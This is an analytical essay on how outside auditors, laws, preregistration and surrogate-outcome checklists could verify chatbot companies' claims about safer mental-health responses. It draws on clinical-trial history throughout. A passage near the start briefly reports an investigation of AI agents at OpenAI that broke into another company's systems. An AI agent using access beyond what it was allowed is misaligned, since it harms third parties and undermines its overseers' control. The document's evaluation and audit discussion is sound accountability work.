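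In a pilot described in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR study conversations without reading them. The researchers wrote questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user, and Claude answered them on Anthropic's own servers for about 250,000 conversations for each research team. The researchers received only counts and descriptions of groups of similar conversations. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from these results and failed.

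METR sampled usage from before and after the release of a new Claude model so that it could compare the two. An auditor could check a claimed reduction in harmful responses the same way, by comparing how many replies from each version broke a given rule.

The method would need some changes for mental health. OpenAI estimates that 1 message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania. If the same rate held for conversations, 250,000 random conversations would include about 25, so the auditor would have to sample likely cases more heavily. Anthropic also drops any group that is too small, to protect privacy, which could remove the rare failures an auditor is looking for. Its staff then withheld groups covering 3-4% of each partner's conversations. This mostly didn't affect the research, but 3% could include every conversation about psychosis. Claude reads the conversations, so an auditor would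 need clinicians to check its answers. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where there is none.

Clinicians could do this checking at the company's offices, under a confidentiality agreement, with no copies leaving the building. In a precedent outside mental health, MINT Research reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI in 2026 investigating how its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and worked through about 1,300 transcripts. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose during training. On-site access protects users well, but the company may still decide which questions the visitors can ask.

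A company may worry that an auditor will leak its test cases, and an auditor may worry that the company will train on the auditor's test cases. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people often overlook the second risk. When an auditor tests a model through the company's API, every prompt passes through the company's servers in readable form.

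In August 2026, AVERI and Google reported a test that kept AVERI's prompts hidden from Google and Google's model hidden from AVERI. They ran it in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. AVERI supplied encrypted prompts that nobody had used before, and Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

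MINT Research explains the pilot's limits: AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, Google's own services verified the enclave, and the model was small enough to run on a single chip. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and neither published a score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe Gemini is. A mental-health auditor could still use an enclave to run new cases on the old and new versions of a chatbot and publish both failure rates.

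An auditor can disclose its method while keeping some test cases secret. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) tells evaluators to document their methods and data but allows them to withhold details that would undermine the test. For example, an auditor could supplement OpenAI's open MentalHealthBench with a secret set of cases that OpenAI couldn't train on.

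Cost is the weakest objection, at least for large companies. If undesired responses fell from 20% to 7% of relevant replies, that would be a 65% reduction. With 500 relevant replies graded by clinicians from each period, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 50% to 76%, enough to confirm a large improvement. At three clinicians per reply, ten minutes per grade and $200 an hour, the grading would cost $100,000. If the rates were 2% and 0.7%, the same precision would take about 5,500 replies from each period and cost $1.1 million. Finding the relevant replies would add to the cost. OpenAI could afford this, though a small chatbot company might struggle to.

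The objection that auditors depend on the companies for access is harder to answer. Auditors know that a company can decline to work with them again if they embarrass it. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African projects that evaluated AI systems. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access behind them had at most partial independence. Transluce has far more resources than most of those projects, but it also needed the companies' consent for the special access and the usage patterns.

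Contracts can help by specifying in advance what the company may review. Anthropic limited its review to privacy, confidential information, details that could enable misuse, and accuracy, and its partners were free to publish unflattering results. OpenAI lets outside assessors publish detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". These terms are reasonable if the company applies them narrowly, but unless assessors have a legal right of access, the company can still refuse to sign the next contract.

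### What the law requires

No US law yet requires a chatbot company to let an auditor check a figure like OpenAI's. California comes closest to requiring figures of any kind. Its companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple conversations, which may well include ChatGPT. Operators must have and publish a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue.

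From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. The office will publish the data. But a count of referrals can't show how often a chatbot replied badly. It could rise because more users were in crisis, because the chatbot had become better at noticing them, or because it had started to give a hotline number to everyone. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it.

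In *AI Chatbots* (2026), the Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS, counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states that year. Sixteen states had passed laws by the end of July, despite a White House executive order that discourages burdensome state laws on AI but exempts child safety. The commission still found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting. It also concluded that social-media companies' voluntary commitments had been largely ineffective, and recommended that Virginia legislate.

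Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Under Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits every year from 2028 and publish summaries. The auditors will check whether developers meet their obligations. Legislators have mostly written such laws to address catastrophic risks, so the audits may never cover claims about how models respond to suicidal users. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. In January 2026, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure that included independent audits, but only of risks to children.

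State attorneys general have asked for more than any of these laws require. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI, about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce delusions. They wanted third parties to be able to audit the models, evaluate them before release without retaliation, and publish the findings without the company's approval. They also wanted companies to notify users who had received harmful replies. They asked for commitments by mid-January 2026 and warned that companies might be breaking existing state laws, but their letter created no new duty. Publication without company approval would go further than OpenAI's terms for outside assessors, unless OpenAI's accuracy review gives the company no power to block a report.

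In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC can compel answers and publish what it learns, but the companies don't have to publish anything themselves. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) notes that OpenAI set up an eight-person expert council on well-being after the inquiry began. It also found that OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek did not name anyone on their websites who was accountable for responsible AI.

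The FTC's advertising rules are more directly relevant to the October claim. A company must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before making it, and if it says that tests support the claim, it must have those tests. Claims about health benefits or safety need "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which for health benefits usually means randomized trials in people. If OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT prevents suicides, it would need that kind of evidence. But it claimed only that undesired responses had become rarer, so its internal measurements might be enough.

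But the FTC holds companies responsible for what reasonable consumers take a claim to mean. If many people read "65-80%" as a reduction in harm, OpenAI could need evidence about harm. The company's explanations of what it measured would count in its favor if readers notice them.

In 2025, the FTC challenged Workado's advertised claim that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, because the company had built the tool for academic writing. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without evidence. The case is fairly similar to OpenAI's use of a test set that doesn't resemble ordinary use, although OpenAI, unlike Workado, warned readers that its hard cases weren't typical.

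Medical-device regulators have a limited role. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Makers of general-purpose chatbots don't market them for this, so the FDA doesn't review them before release, even if many people use them as therapists. An FDA advisory committee discussed mental-health devices based on generative AI in November 2025, when the agency had not yet authorized any. Regulators infer intended use partly from advertising, so a company that promotes its chatbot's skill with suicidal users may be more likely to be regulated than one that publishes nothing.

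### Lawsuits over safety claims

States can also challenge a company's claims in court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

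The October 2025 figures could help either side. OpenAI can cite them as evidence that it looked for failures and reduced them. The states can point out that the August model failed 73% of the mental-health cases in OpenAI's own test, and ask what the company was telling the public about safety at the time. OpenAI would presumably answer that it chose those cases because they were difficult.

A court can order a company to hand over documents that no auditor could demand, such as the starting rates, the graders' instructions and the results OpenAI chose not to publish. But lawsuits are a slow and unreliable substitute for an audit. Judges often let companies keep such documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone outside it has seen them.

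## Registering a claim before the results are known

A company that measures many things can announce whichever improved most. Nepal and colleagues, who tested what chatbots do when users refuse help, compared GPT-5.6 Luna with its successor, GPT-6 Luna. After a refusal, the share of replies that failed to ask about the user's safety fell from 3.0% to 0.8%. But the share of conversations in which the chatbot still recommended outside help after ten refusals also fell, from 66.0% to 20.7%. OpenAI could have announced the first result as a 73% reduction and left out the second without writing anything false.

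A company can also find an improvement by chance alone. Suppose it runs 20 independent tests comparing a new version of a chatbot with an equally good old one, at the usual 5% significance level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Some false positives will make the new version look worse, but the chance of at least one false improvement is still about 40%.

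Four behaviors, three graders and two time windows make 24 combinations, which is already more than 20 tests. These tests would share many of the same replies, so they wouldn't be independent and the risk would be somewhat lower.

Even when an update helps, a company can exaggerate the benefit by reporting only its largest result. If the true reduction is 40% and the company measures it in ten independent ways, each with a standard error of 10 percentage points, the largest of the ten results will be about 55% on average.

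OpenAI's October headline gave a reduction of 65-80%, although the scores from its automated tests imply larger ones, about 90% for mental health and about 95% for emotional reliance. It also published the clinicians' lower figures. But outsiders don't know what else it measured. A statistician can correct for 20 tests by requiring each to pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, but only if the company discloses that it ran 20. Registration avoids this problem because the company has to name its main comparison publicly before it has the results.

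### What registration did in medicine

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so almost half might have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results.

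Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. They could rule out tougher comparisons as the cause, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But usual care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Many of the researchers must also have registered after their work had begun, because 18 of the 25 later trials in the paper's table had started before 2000, the year the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, by contrast, found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favor the drug as unregistered ones.

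Research on antidepressants shows more directly what readers miss. Drug companies have to give the FDA their protocols before trials start and report all the results when they apply for approval, so the FDA's files work much like a registry. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared these files with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that suggested success, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files. The study couldn't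 determine whether authors and companies had held the missing trials back or journals had turned them down.

A follow-up with the same title, by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), covered 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials that appeared in print as negative rose from 11% to 47%. Their list of trials also suggests that registration helped. All 22 trials with a registry number appeared in print, although two negative ones appeared only in an article that presented them as a success. Six of the eight trials without a number never appeared. The unregistered trials may have differed in other ways, such as being older. Turner and colleagues think that new rules on registration and reporting played a major role in the improvement, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused it anyway.

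Nobody holds a similar file on chatbots. If a company ran 36 disappointing comparisons and published none of them, the public would have no way to find out.

### Switched outcomes

A researcher can also publish a disappointing trial but change what counts as its main result, which is called outcome switching. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* found ten negative antidepressant trials that were published as positive because their authors omitted unfavorable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Outcome switching continued after registration became standard.

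Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They compared each article with the plan made before the trial began and found undeclared discrepancies in 58. Authors correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. CONSORT, the reporting standard for trials, allows authors to change an outcome if they declare and explain the change.

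The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals published none. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents. That comparison had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

*COMPare* had no unregistered trials for comparison, so it can't show whether registration reduces switching. The team also didn't judge whether the changes made the treatments look better. Eight earlier studies they cite examined this and found that switching favored significant results in half of the trials.

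Part of the difficulty was the length of the plans, which listed an average of 12 secondary outcomes per trial. A chatbot company could register a single main outcome, so that a journalist could check in a few minutes whether the company's announcement matched it.

### CHART

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is a reporting guideline for studies of chatbots' health advice. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, developed it after reviewing 137 such studies. Fewer than 40% of these gave basic details such as the date of the test or the number of prompts. After 531 people voted on candidate items, a panel of 48 experts and others settled on 12 items with 39 parts.

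Under CHART, researchers should identify the exact version of the chatbot and provide the prompts, the dates and all the replies. They should define a good reply, explain how they chose the sample size, and state who graded the replies and whether the graders knew which chatbot had written them. They should also report harmful replies and the study's funding. A companion paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), adds that researchers should set the sample size in advance, give confidence intervals, and distinguish planned analyses from those added later.

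CHART also has an item for the study protocol, but researchers can complete the checklist without registering one. Nepal and colleagues completed it and stated that they had not registered a protocol. However, they fixed the number of conversations in advance and used the same script for every chatbot, which gave them less freedom to choose a convenient result.

Other recent studies have taken similar partial steps. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a test of advice on mouth ulcers that used CHART, chose safety as its main outcome in advance. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis health advice* had no registered protocol, but defined its criteria and statistical methods before scoring the replies. These are good habits, but without a dated public record,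 readers have to trust the researchers' account of what they decided and when.

OpenAI has come closer to registering its claims with forecasts such as the one for GPT-5.6's rate of undesired mental-health responses. A public forecast can serve much of the purpose of registration if the company later measures the real rate the way it said it would and publishes the result.

### A model registration for a chatbot update

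The table uses invented figures to show what a company could register before releasing an update. In this example, the company plans to assign users at random to the old or the new version.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model A (the current default) and model B (the update), each with its usual instructions and safeguards |
| Population | Adults who write in English and allow the company to review their chats, for one week |
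| Primary outcome | Users who receive at least one seriously undesired response about suicide, psychosis or mania, per 100,000 users assigned to each version |
| Definition of "seriously undesired" | A reply that breaks the attached taxonomy and that clinicians think could increase the danger to the user |
| Detector and grader | The same fixed versions for both groups |
| Validation | Clinicians who don't know which model replied check every conversation the automated grader fails and a random 1,000 that it passes |
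| Sample size | 2 million users per version |
| Smallest meaningful change | A 30% fall, from an expected 20 users per 100,000 to 14 |
| Harms | Refusals of 5,000 harmless questions about mental health, where the 95% interval must exclude a rise of 0.5 percentage points or more |
| Secondary outcomes | Results for suicide, psychosis and mania separately, and whether the chatbot drops the subject when a user declines help |
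| Early stopping | The company stops if model B is clearly worse, and still publishes the results |
| Publication | Counts for both groups within 60 days of the end of the test, whatever they show |

The expected rate of 20 per 100,000 assumes that 0.2% of users have a relevant conversation during the week and that 10% of those users get a seriously undesired response. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the rates for the old and new versions, the number of users needed per version for a 90% chance of detecting the difference is roughly:

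*n* = 10.5 × (*p*₀ + *p*₁) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

This gives about 1 million, which the company doubles to allow for cases the detector misses and for grading errors. If the rate fell as expected, about 400 users of the old version and 280 of the new one would get such a response. The 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 18% to 40%, before allowing for those errors.

It matters that a company registers its claim before the test starts. If it registers an analysis of conversations already on its servers, outsiders can't tell whether it looked at them first. Drug researchers who register on time can't look at their data first as easily, because they haven't yet treated any patients.

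The company can still report anything else it finds, as long as it labels the finding as unplanned. It can also change the plan if it gives the date of the change and the reason for it.

### Objections

In its October post, OpenAI warned that because its tools change, "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". This is a good reason not to freeze a taxonomy for years, but a registration only has to fix the rules for one comparison. When the rules change, the company can score the same replies from both models under the old and new rules.

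| | Old model fails | New model fails | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 10% | 6% | 40% |
| New, stricter rules | 15% | 12% | 20% |

In this invented example, the new model is better under both sets of rules, but the size of the improvement depends on which set the company uses. If the company scored the old model under the old rules and the new model under the new ones, the failure rate would seem to rise from 10% to 12%. In the same way, more lenient new rules could make a model seem better when it isn't.

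A company may also object that publishing test cases spoils them, because developers can then train on them. The company can instead deposit the cases with a third party in a sealed file and publish the file's hash, a short code that a program calculates from the contents. The hash reveals nothing useful about the cases, but even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, so the third party can later confirm that the company used the cases it deposited.

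But a hash can't show that the company deposited only one set of test cases. The company could seal ten sets, run them all and open the one with the best result. The registration therefore has to name one set as the basis for the main outcome, and the third party has to disclose how many sets it holds. Sealing also doesn't stop the company from training on its own copy, so an outsider should write the cases if the claim depends on them. After publishing the result, the company can release the cases for others to examine, then use a new set for the next test.

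Companies may not want to reveal their plans to competitors, so they could keep the registration private too, publishing only its hash before the test and the full text on the day of the announcement. They release models every few weeks, but most of the text could stay the same from one update to the next, so the extra work would be modest.

Enforcement is harder. US law requires companies and other sponsors to register many clinical trials and report the results, but Turner and colleagues note that the government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in accrued fines. A chatbot company that ignored its own voluntary registration would face no fine, but reporters and regulators would have a dated document to compare with its headline claim.

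## Response grades as a substitute for patient outcomes

Registration can show that a company reported the comparison it had planned, but that comparison is still between two sets of replies. The replies matter because of what might happen to the user afterwards, so a response grade is a surrogate outcome.

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) defines a surrogate as a laboratory measurement or physical sign that stands in for how a patient "feels, functions or survives". For example, blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes, and tumor shrinkage is a surrogate for survival. A response grade barely fits this definition because it assesses the AI's reply, which is comparable to the treatment, rather than the patient's condition after receiving it. In an offline evaluation, no patient receives the reply.

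### From a reply to an outcome

A better reply can prevent a suicide attempt by way of a crisis line only if several things happen in turn.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The chatbot notices the danger and recommends help | It misses a hint |
| Reading | The user takes in the reply and believes it | The user skims a familiar hotline message or feels brushed off |
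| Action | The user calls | The user fears a visit from the police, or only wants to chat |
| Help | Someone answers and handles the call well | The wait is too long |
| Outcome | The help changes what the person does | The crisis returns a month later |

Response grades cover only the first row. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a similar model of how people reach psychiatric care, in which some drop out at every stage because of stigma, cost, waiting lists or distrust. By some counts, more than half of people with mental-health conditions never seek treatment. Many hide suicidal thoughts because they fear someone will send the police or commit them to a hospital.

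A fall in failed responses doesn't show how many suicide attempts an update prevents. Suppose, using invented rates, that an update raises the share of suicidal users who get a proper referral from 80% to 93%, which cuts failures by 65%. Of every 1,000 such users, 130 more get a referral. If a fifth of them call because of it, there are 26 extra callers. If a call prevents an attempt by one caller in 50, the update prevents about one attempt for every 2,000 suicidal users. With 1.5 million such users a week, it would prevent about 750 attempts weekly, a worthwhile benefit. But the company would measure the same 65% fall in failures if the calls prevented no attempts.

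### The heart drugs that raised deaths

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from cardiology. Patients whose hearts produce extra, irregular beats have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed these beats, and the FDA approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms, although nobody had tested whether they reduced deaths. Eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year took them.

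The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then randomly assigned heart attack survivors to a drug or a placebo. It included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so everyone in the comparison had already responded well on the surrogate measure. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths. Later results showed a higher risk of death with moricizine too.

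The doctors who prescribed these drugs had a plausible theory and a strong correlation, but Fleming and DeMets point out that a measure can correlate with patient outcomes without being a valid substitute for them.

The same surrogate can also be misleading for one treatment and reliable for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and overall deaths by 30%. A chatbot company could raise its grades by training the model to listen better or by adding a hotline number to every reply, and there is no reason to expect the two changes to help users equally.

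### How a surrogate fails

Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a surrogate can fail, and all of them could apply to response grades.

Response grades may correlate with patient outcomes even if the responses don't cause those outcomes. Users who get bad responses may do worse than others because they were more ill to begin with and had longer, stranger conversations. In that case, better responses would do little to help them.

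A treatment may affect only one of several causes of a patient's outcome. For example, a company can improve a chatbot's replies without changing a user's debts, loneliness or access to a gun.

Response grades may also miss some of a chatbot's effects. For example, a chatbot that keeps someone company through a bad night may help them in ways that no rubric measures.

Fleming and DeMets are most concerned about side effects unrelated to the surrogate. People who tire of hotline messages might stop telling the chatbot that they are suicidal, or switch to a less careful one. The first chatbot's grades wouldn't fall, and might rise if the most difficult users left.

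Even a surrogate with none of these faults can mislead if an intervention changes it too little or too briefly to affect the outcome. A person may remain at risk for years, so a good reply that takes a minute to read may not change what happens to them.

### Tests of a surrogate

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the outcome. If *T* is the patient outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment, then:

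P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

Users who received acceptable chatbot replies should fare equally well whichever model wrote them. The same should be true among users who received undesired replies. The invented figures below show why this matters; "harm" could be a suicide attempt within a year.

| | Undesired replies | Harm after an acceptable reply | Harm after an undesired reply | Harm overall |
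|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 2% | 4% | 2.4% |
| New model, if the test holds | 7% | 2% | 4% | 2.1% |
| New model, if it doesn't | 7% | 2.6% | 4% | 2.7% |

Undesired responses fall by 65% in both versions of the example. In the version where Prentice's test holds, harm falls by only 11%, because most harm happens to people who got acceptable replies. In the version where it doesn't hold, harm rises by 12%, which could happen if the new model's acceptable replies were colder and more people gave up on the conversation.

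Prentice's test is hard to use because researchers must already have measured the patient outcome, and a surrogate rarely captures a treatment's whole effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) calls the test conceptually important but of limited practical use. Researchers can instead compare many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. If the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most, researchers can use the surrogate to predict a treatment's effect on the outcome in the next trial.

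Blood pressure does fairly well on this trial-level test. In an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, larger falls in blood pressure were associated with larger falls in strokes, heart failure and deaths, though the benefit varied between classes of drug. Cancer surrogates do worse. In one review, the effects on 52% of them correlated weakly (0.7 or less) with the effects on survival, and 23% had a correlation of at least 0.85.

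The same method can yield a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that reliably predicts a benefit to patients. If the threshold for chatbots were a 50% cut in undesired responses, a 65% cut would predict a benefit and a 39% cut would not. Nobody knows the threshold, because chatbots have no collection of trials like the one for blood pressure. Companies could start to build one by following up consenting users in the A/B tests they already run.

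### A reporting checklist for surrogates

Manyara and colleagues wrote an 11-item extension to CONSORT for randomized trials whose main outcome is a surrogate, and they note that it could also suit other studies. The table applies the extension to a claimed reduction in undesired responses, combining two items that require the same statement in different parts of a report.

| What the checklist asks for | What a chatbot company could report |
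|---|---|
| A statement that the main outcome is a surrogate, and for what | It graded replies as a substitute for counting suicide attempts and hospital admissions |
| The reason for using a surrogate | Attempts are rare, and the company can't see what users do after they close the app |
| Evidence that the surrogate is valid for this treatment and population | Any studies that link better grades to fewer attempts, or an admission that it knows of none |
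| Whether the sample size reflects the smallest effect that would predict a benefit | That nobody has established this threshold |
| Separate results for each part of a combined outcome | One rate for dangerous replies and another for small lapses |
| What the result implies for patients | That a 65% fall may or may not mean fewer attempts |
| Whether the study could detect harms | That a one-week test can't show whether users gradually stop confiding in the chatbot |
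| Plans to check the patient outcome | A follow-up survey of consenting users, or a reason for having no such plan |
| Whether participants knew that the study used a surrogate | What it told users in the A/B test |
| Access to data on both outcomes | How outside researchers can apply |

A company could fill in most of these rows in a few hours. Filling in the row on combined outcomes would have improved OpenAI's October announcement most, because OpenAI didn't separate small lapses from dangerous answers. If small lapses accounted for most of the 65% fall, readers could infer little from it about suicide attempts.

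Medical researchers often neglect these points too. Among 109 trial reports from 2005 and 2006 that used a surrogate as the main outcome, only 34% discussed whether the surrogate was valid. Manyara and colleagues looked for an example of a trial in which researchers had told participants about the surrogate, and couldn't find one.

### Does a referral lead to a call?

Referral to a crisis service is the best-studied part of the chain. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested a way to make referrals more effective on Koko, a peer-support app that Morris co-founded. Software and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of crisis services.

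The app also asked half of them how likely they were to use the list. Only about a fifth answered "very likely". The others could choose from a menu of reasons for not calling and read a short answer to each. Someone who feared a visit from the police, for example, learned that this happens after fewer than 1% of calls. The most common reason, chosen by 53%, was that they just wanted to chat. A chatbot gives these people what they want, which might help them or make them less likely to call anyone.

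When the app followed up, typically about 11 hours later, 48.9% of the people who had received these extra steps said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. But only 41% of users answered. If everyone who didn't answer had used no service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person using a crisis service for every 23 who received the extra steps. Use of services was also self-reported, and some people may have given the answer they thought was expected.

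The trial tested what the app did after showing the hotline list. Both groups saw the list, so the trial can't show whether displaying a hotline makes anyone call. The benefit was no larger for people who read about more of their concerns, so the question alone may have produced it.

A Dutch trial inspired by this one found no such gain. For *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to contact the national helpline. Everyone was asked what was holding them back. One group then read a message tailored to each person's reason, with quotations from counselors and a former help-seeker, and the other group read the website's usual advice.

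Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the other group. The upper end of the confidence interval was a gain of about 4 percentage points. But the tailored group were slightly more satisfied and rated themselves as more likely to contact the helpline in future, at 2.78 on a five-point scale compared with 2.55, so a researcher who measured only intentions would have reported a success.

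Nepal and colleagues cite a review which found that programs to encourage help-seeking improved attitudes but not, on average, behavior. They also note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so a referral may have the least effect on the users a company most wants to reach.

About a third of each Dutch group clicked the helpline button, although fewer than 10% of people who take the website's ordinary self-test go on to its contact page. The gap may arise partly because trial volunteers are unusual, but the trial also ended with a choice between two buttons, one to leave and one for the helpline. The buttons, or the question about what was holding people back, may have increased clicks more than the wording of the advice did. Chatbot companies could easily test this by counting clicks on crisis links, which would at least measure something users do.

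A click on a crisis-line link doesn't show that the user spoke with anyone, and it is hard to establish how much callers benefit when they do. Researchers can't ethically leave some suicidal callers unanswered to create a control group. They can compare callers' distress at the start and end of a call, but people tend to call at their worst moments, so some would have felt better soon anyway.

How the referral happens may also matter. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on teenagers with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where one professional directly connects the patient with another, was better than an electronic referral at getting patients to engage with services. The research did not look at whether they recovered. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that connected suicidal users directly to a person, and the companies instead gave them a number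 to call.

### Which graded behaviors probably matter most

There is better reason to think a graded behavior affects patients when fewer steps separate the reply from the outcome. Withholding information about lethal methods is probably the strongest example, because a user could act on that information without anyone else being involved.

The evidence that withholding information about suicide methods saves lives is indirect. Making it harder for suicidal people to reach lethal means is an established part of suicide prevention, and Saltz and Leibowicz include it among evidence-based approaches. Withholding information differs from locking away a gun because a determined user can look elsewhere. But people can move toward a crisis and back within a single conversation, so even a short delay might save some of them.

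For the same reason, a chatbot should probably get credit for advising a suicidal user to put distance between themselves and anything they might use. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, the share of replies to refusals that gave this advice ranged from none for Grok 4.7 to 97% for GPT-5.6 Luna. It fell from one version to the next in both of OpenAI's pairs, from 95% to 65% and from 97% to 83%. It rose in the Claude and Gemini pairs, but only from 2-14% to 6-29%. An automated grader produced these shares, and chatbots that soon stopped recommending help had fewer replies that could include the advice. Still, a company that reported only how often its chatbot mentioned a hotline would miss these differences.

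The next criterion is not affirming delusions. When a chatbot agrees that the neighbors are sending coded messages, it may strengthen the belief directly, without a third party having to act. Therapists aim to acknowledge a patient's pain while gently questioning distorted thoughts, so a chatbot that simply agrees does the opposite of accepted practice. But much of the evidence of actual harm comes from people who came forward because a chatbot had hurt them, such as the 18 whose chats Moore and colleagues collected for *DelusionEval*. Their accounts make the harm credible without showing how often it happens or how many of these people would have become as ill without a chatbot.

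Displaying a hotline number has the weakest case for improving patient outcomes, because it depends on every step in the chain and neither trial tested it against showing nothing. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call a crisis line is not a safety plan, which is a written list of the person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. A hotline number is still worth showing, because it is easy to add and some people do call. But graders spot it easily, so a company could improve its scores considerably by adding a hotline number, the change least likely to affect outcomes.

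Asking what is keeping someone from getting help has slightly better evidence behind it, with one positive trial and one negative. Chatbots rarely ask this. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, GLM 5.3 asked most often, in 12% of its replies to refusals, and GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in 0.0%.

### The case for grading replies anyway

Some replies are wrong regardless of what happens to the user. A chatbot reply that encourages a user to die is unacceptable even if the user ignores it and recovers, just as hospitals discipline a surgeon who operates drunk even if the patient does well. For replies like these, the grade measures something that matters in itself, so a company that makes them rarer has made an improvement even if it can't prove that it saved lives.

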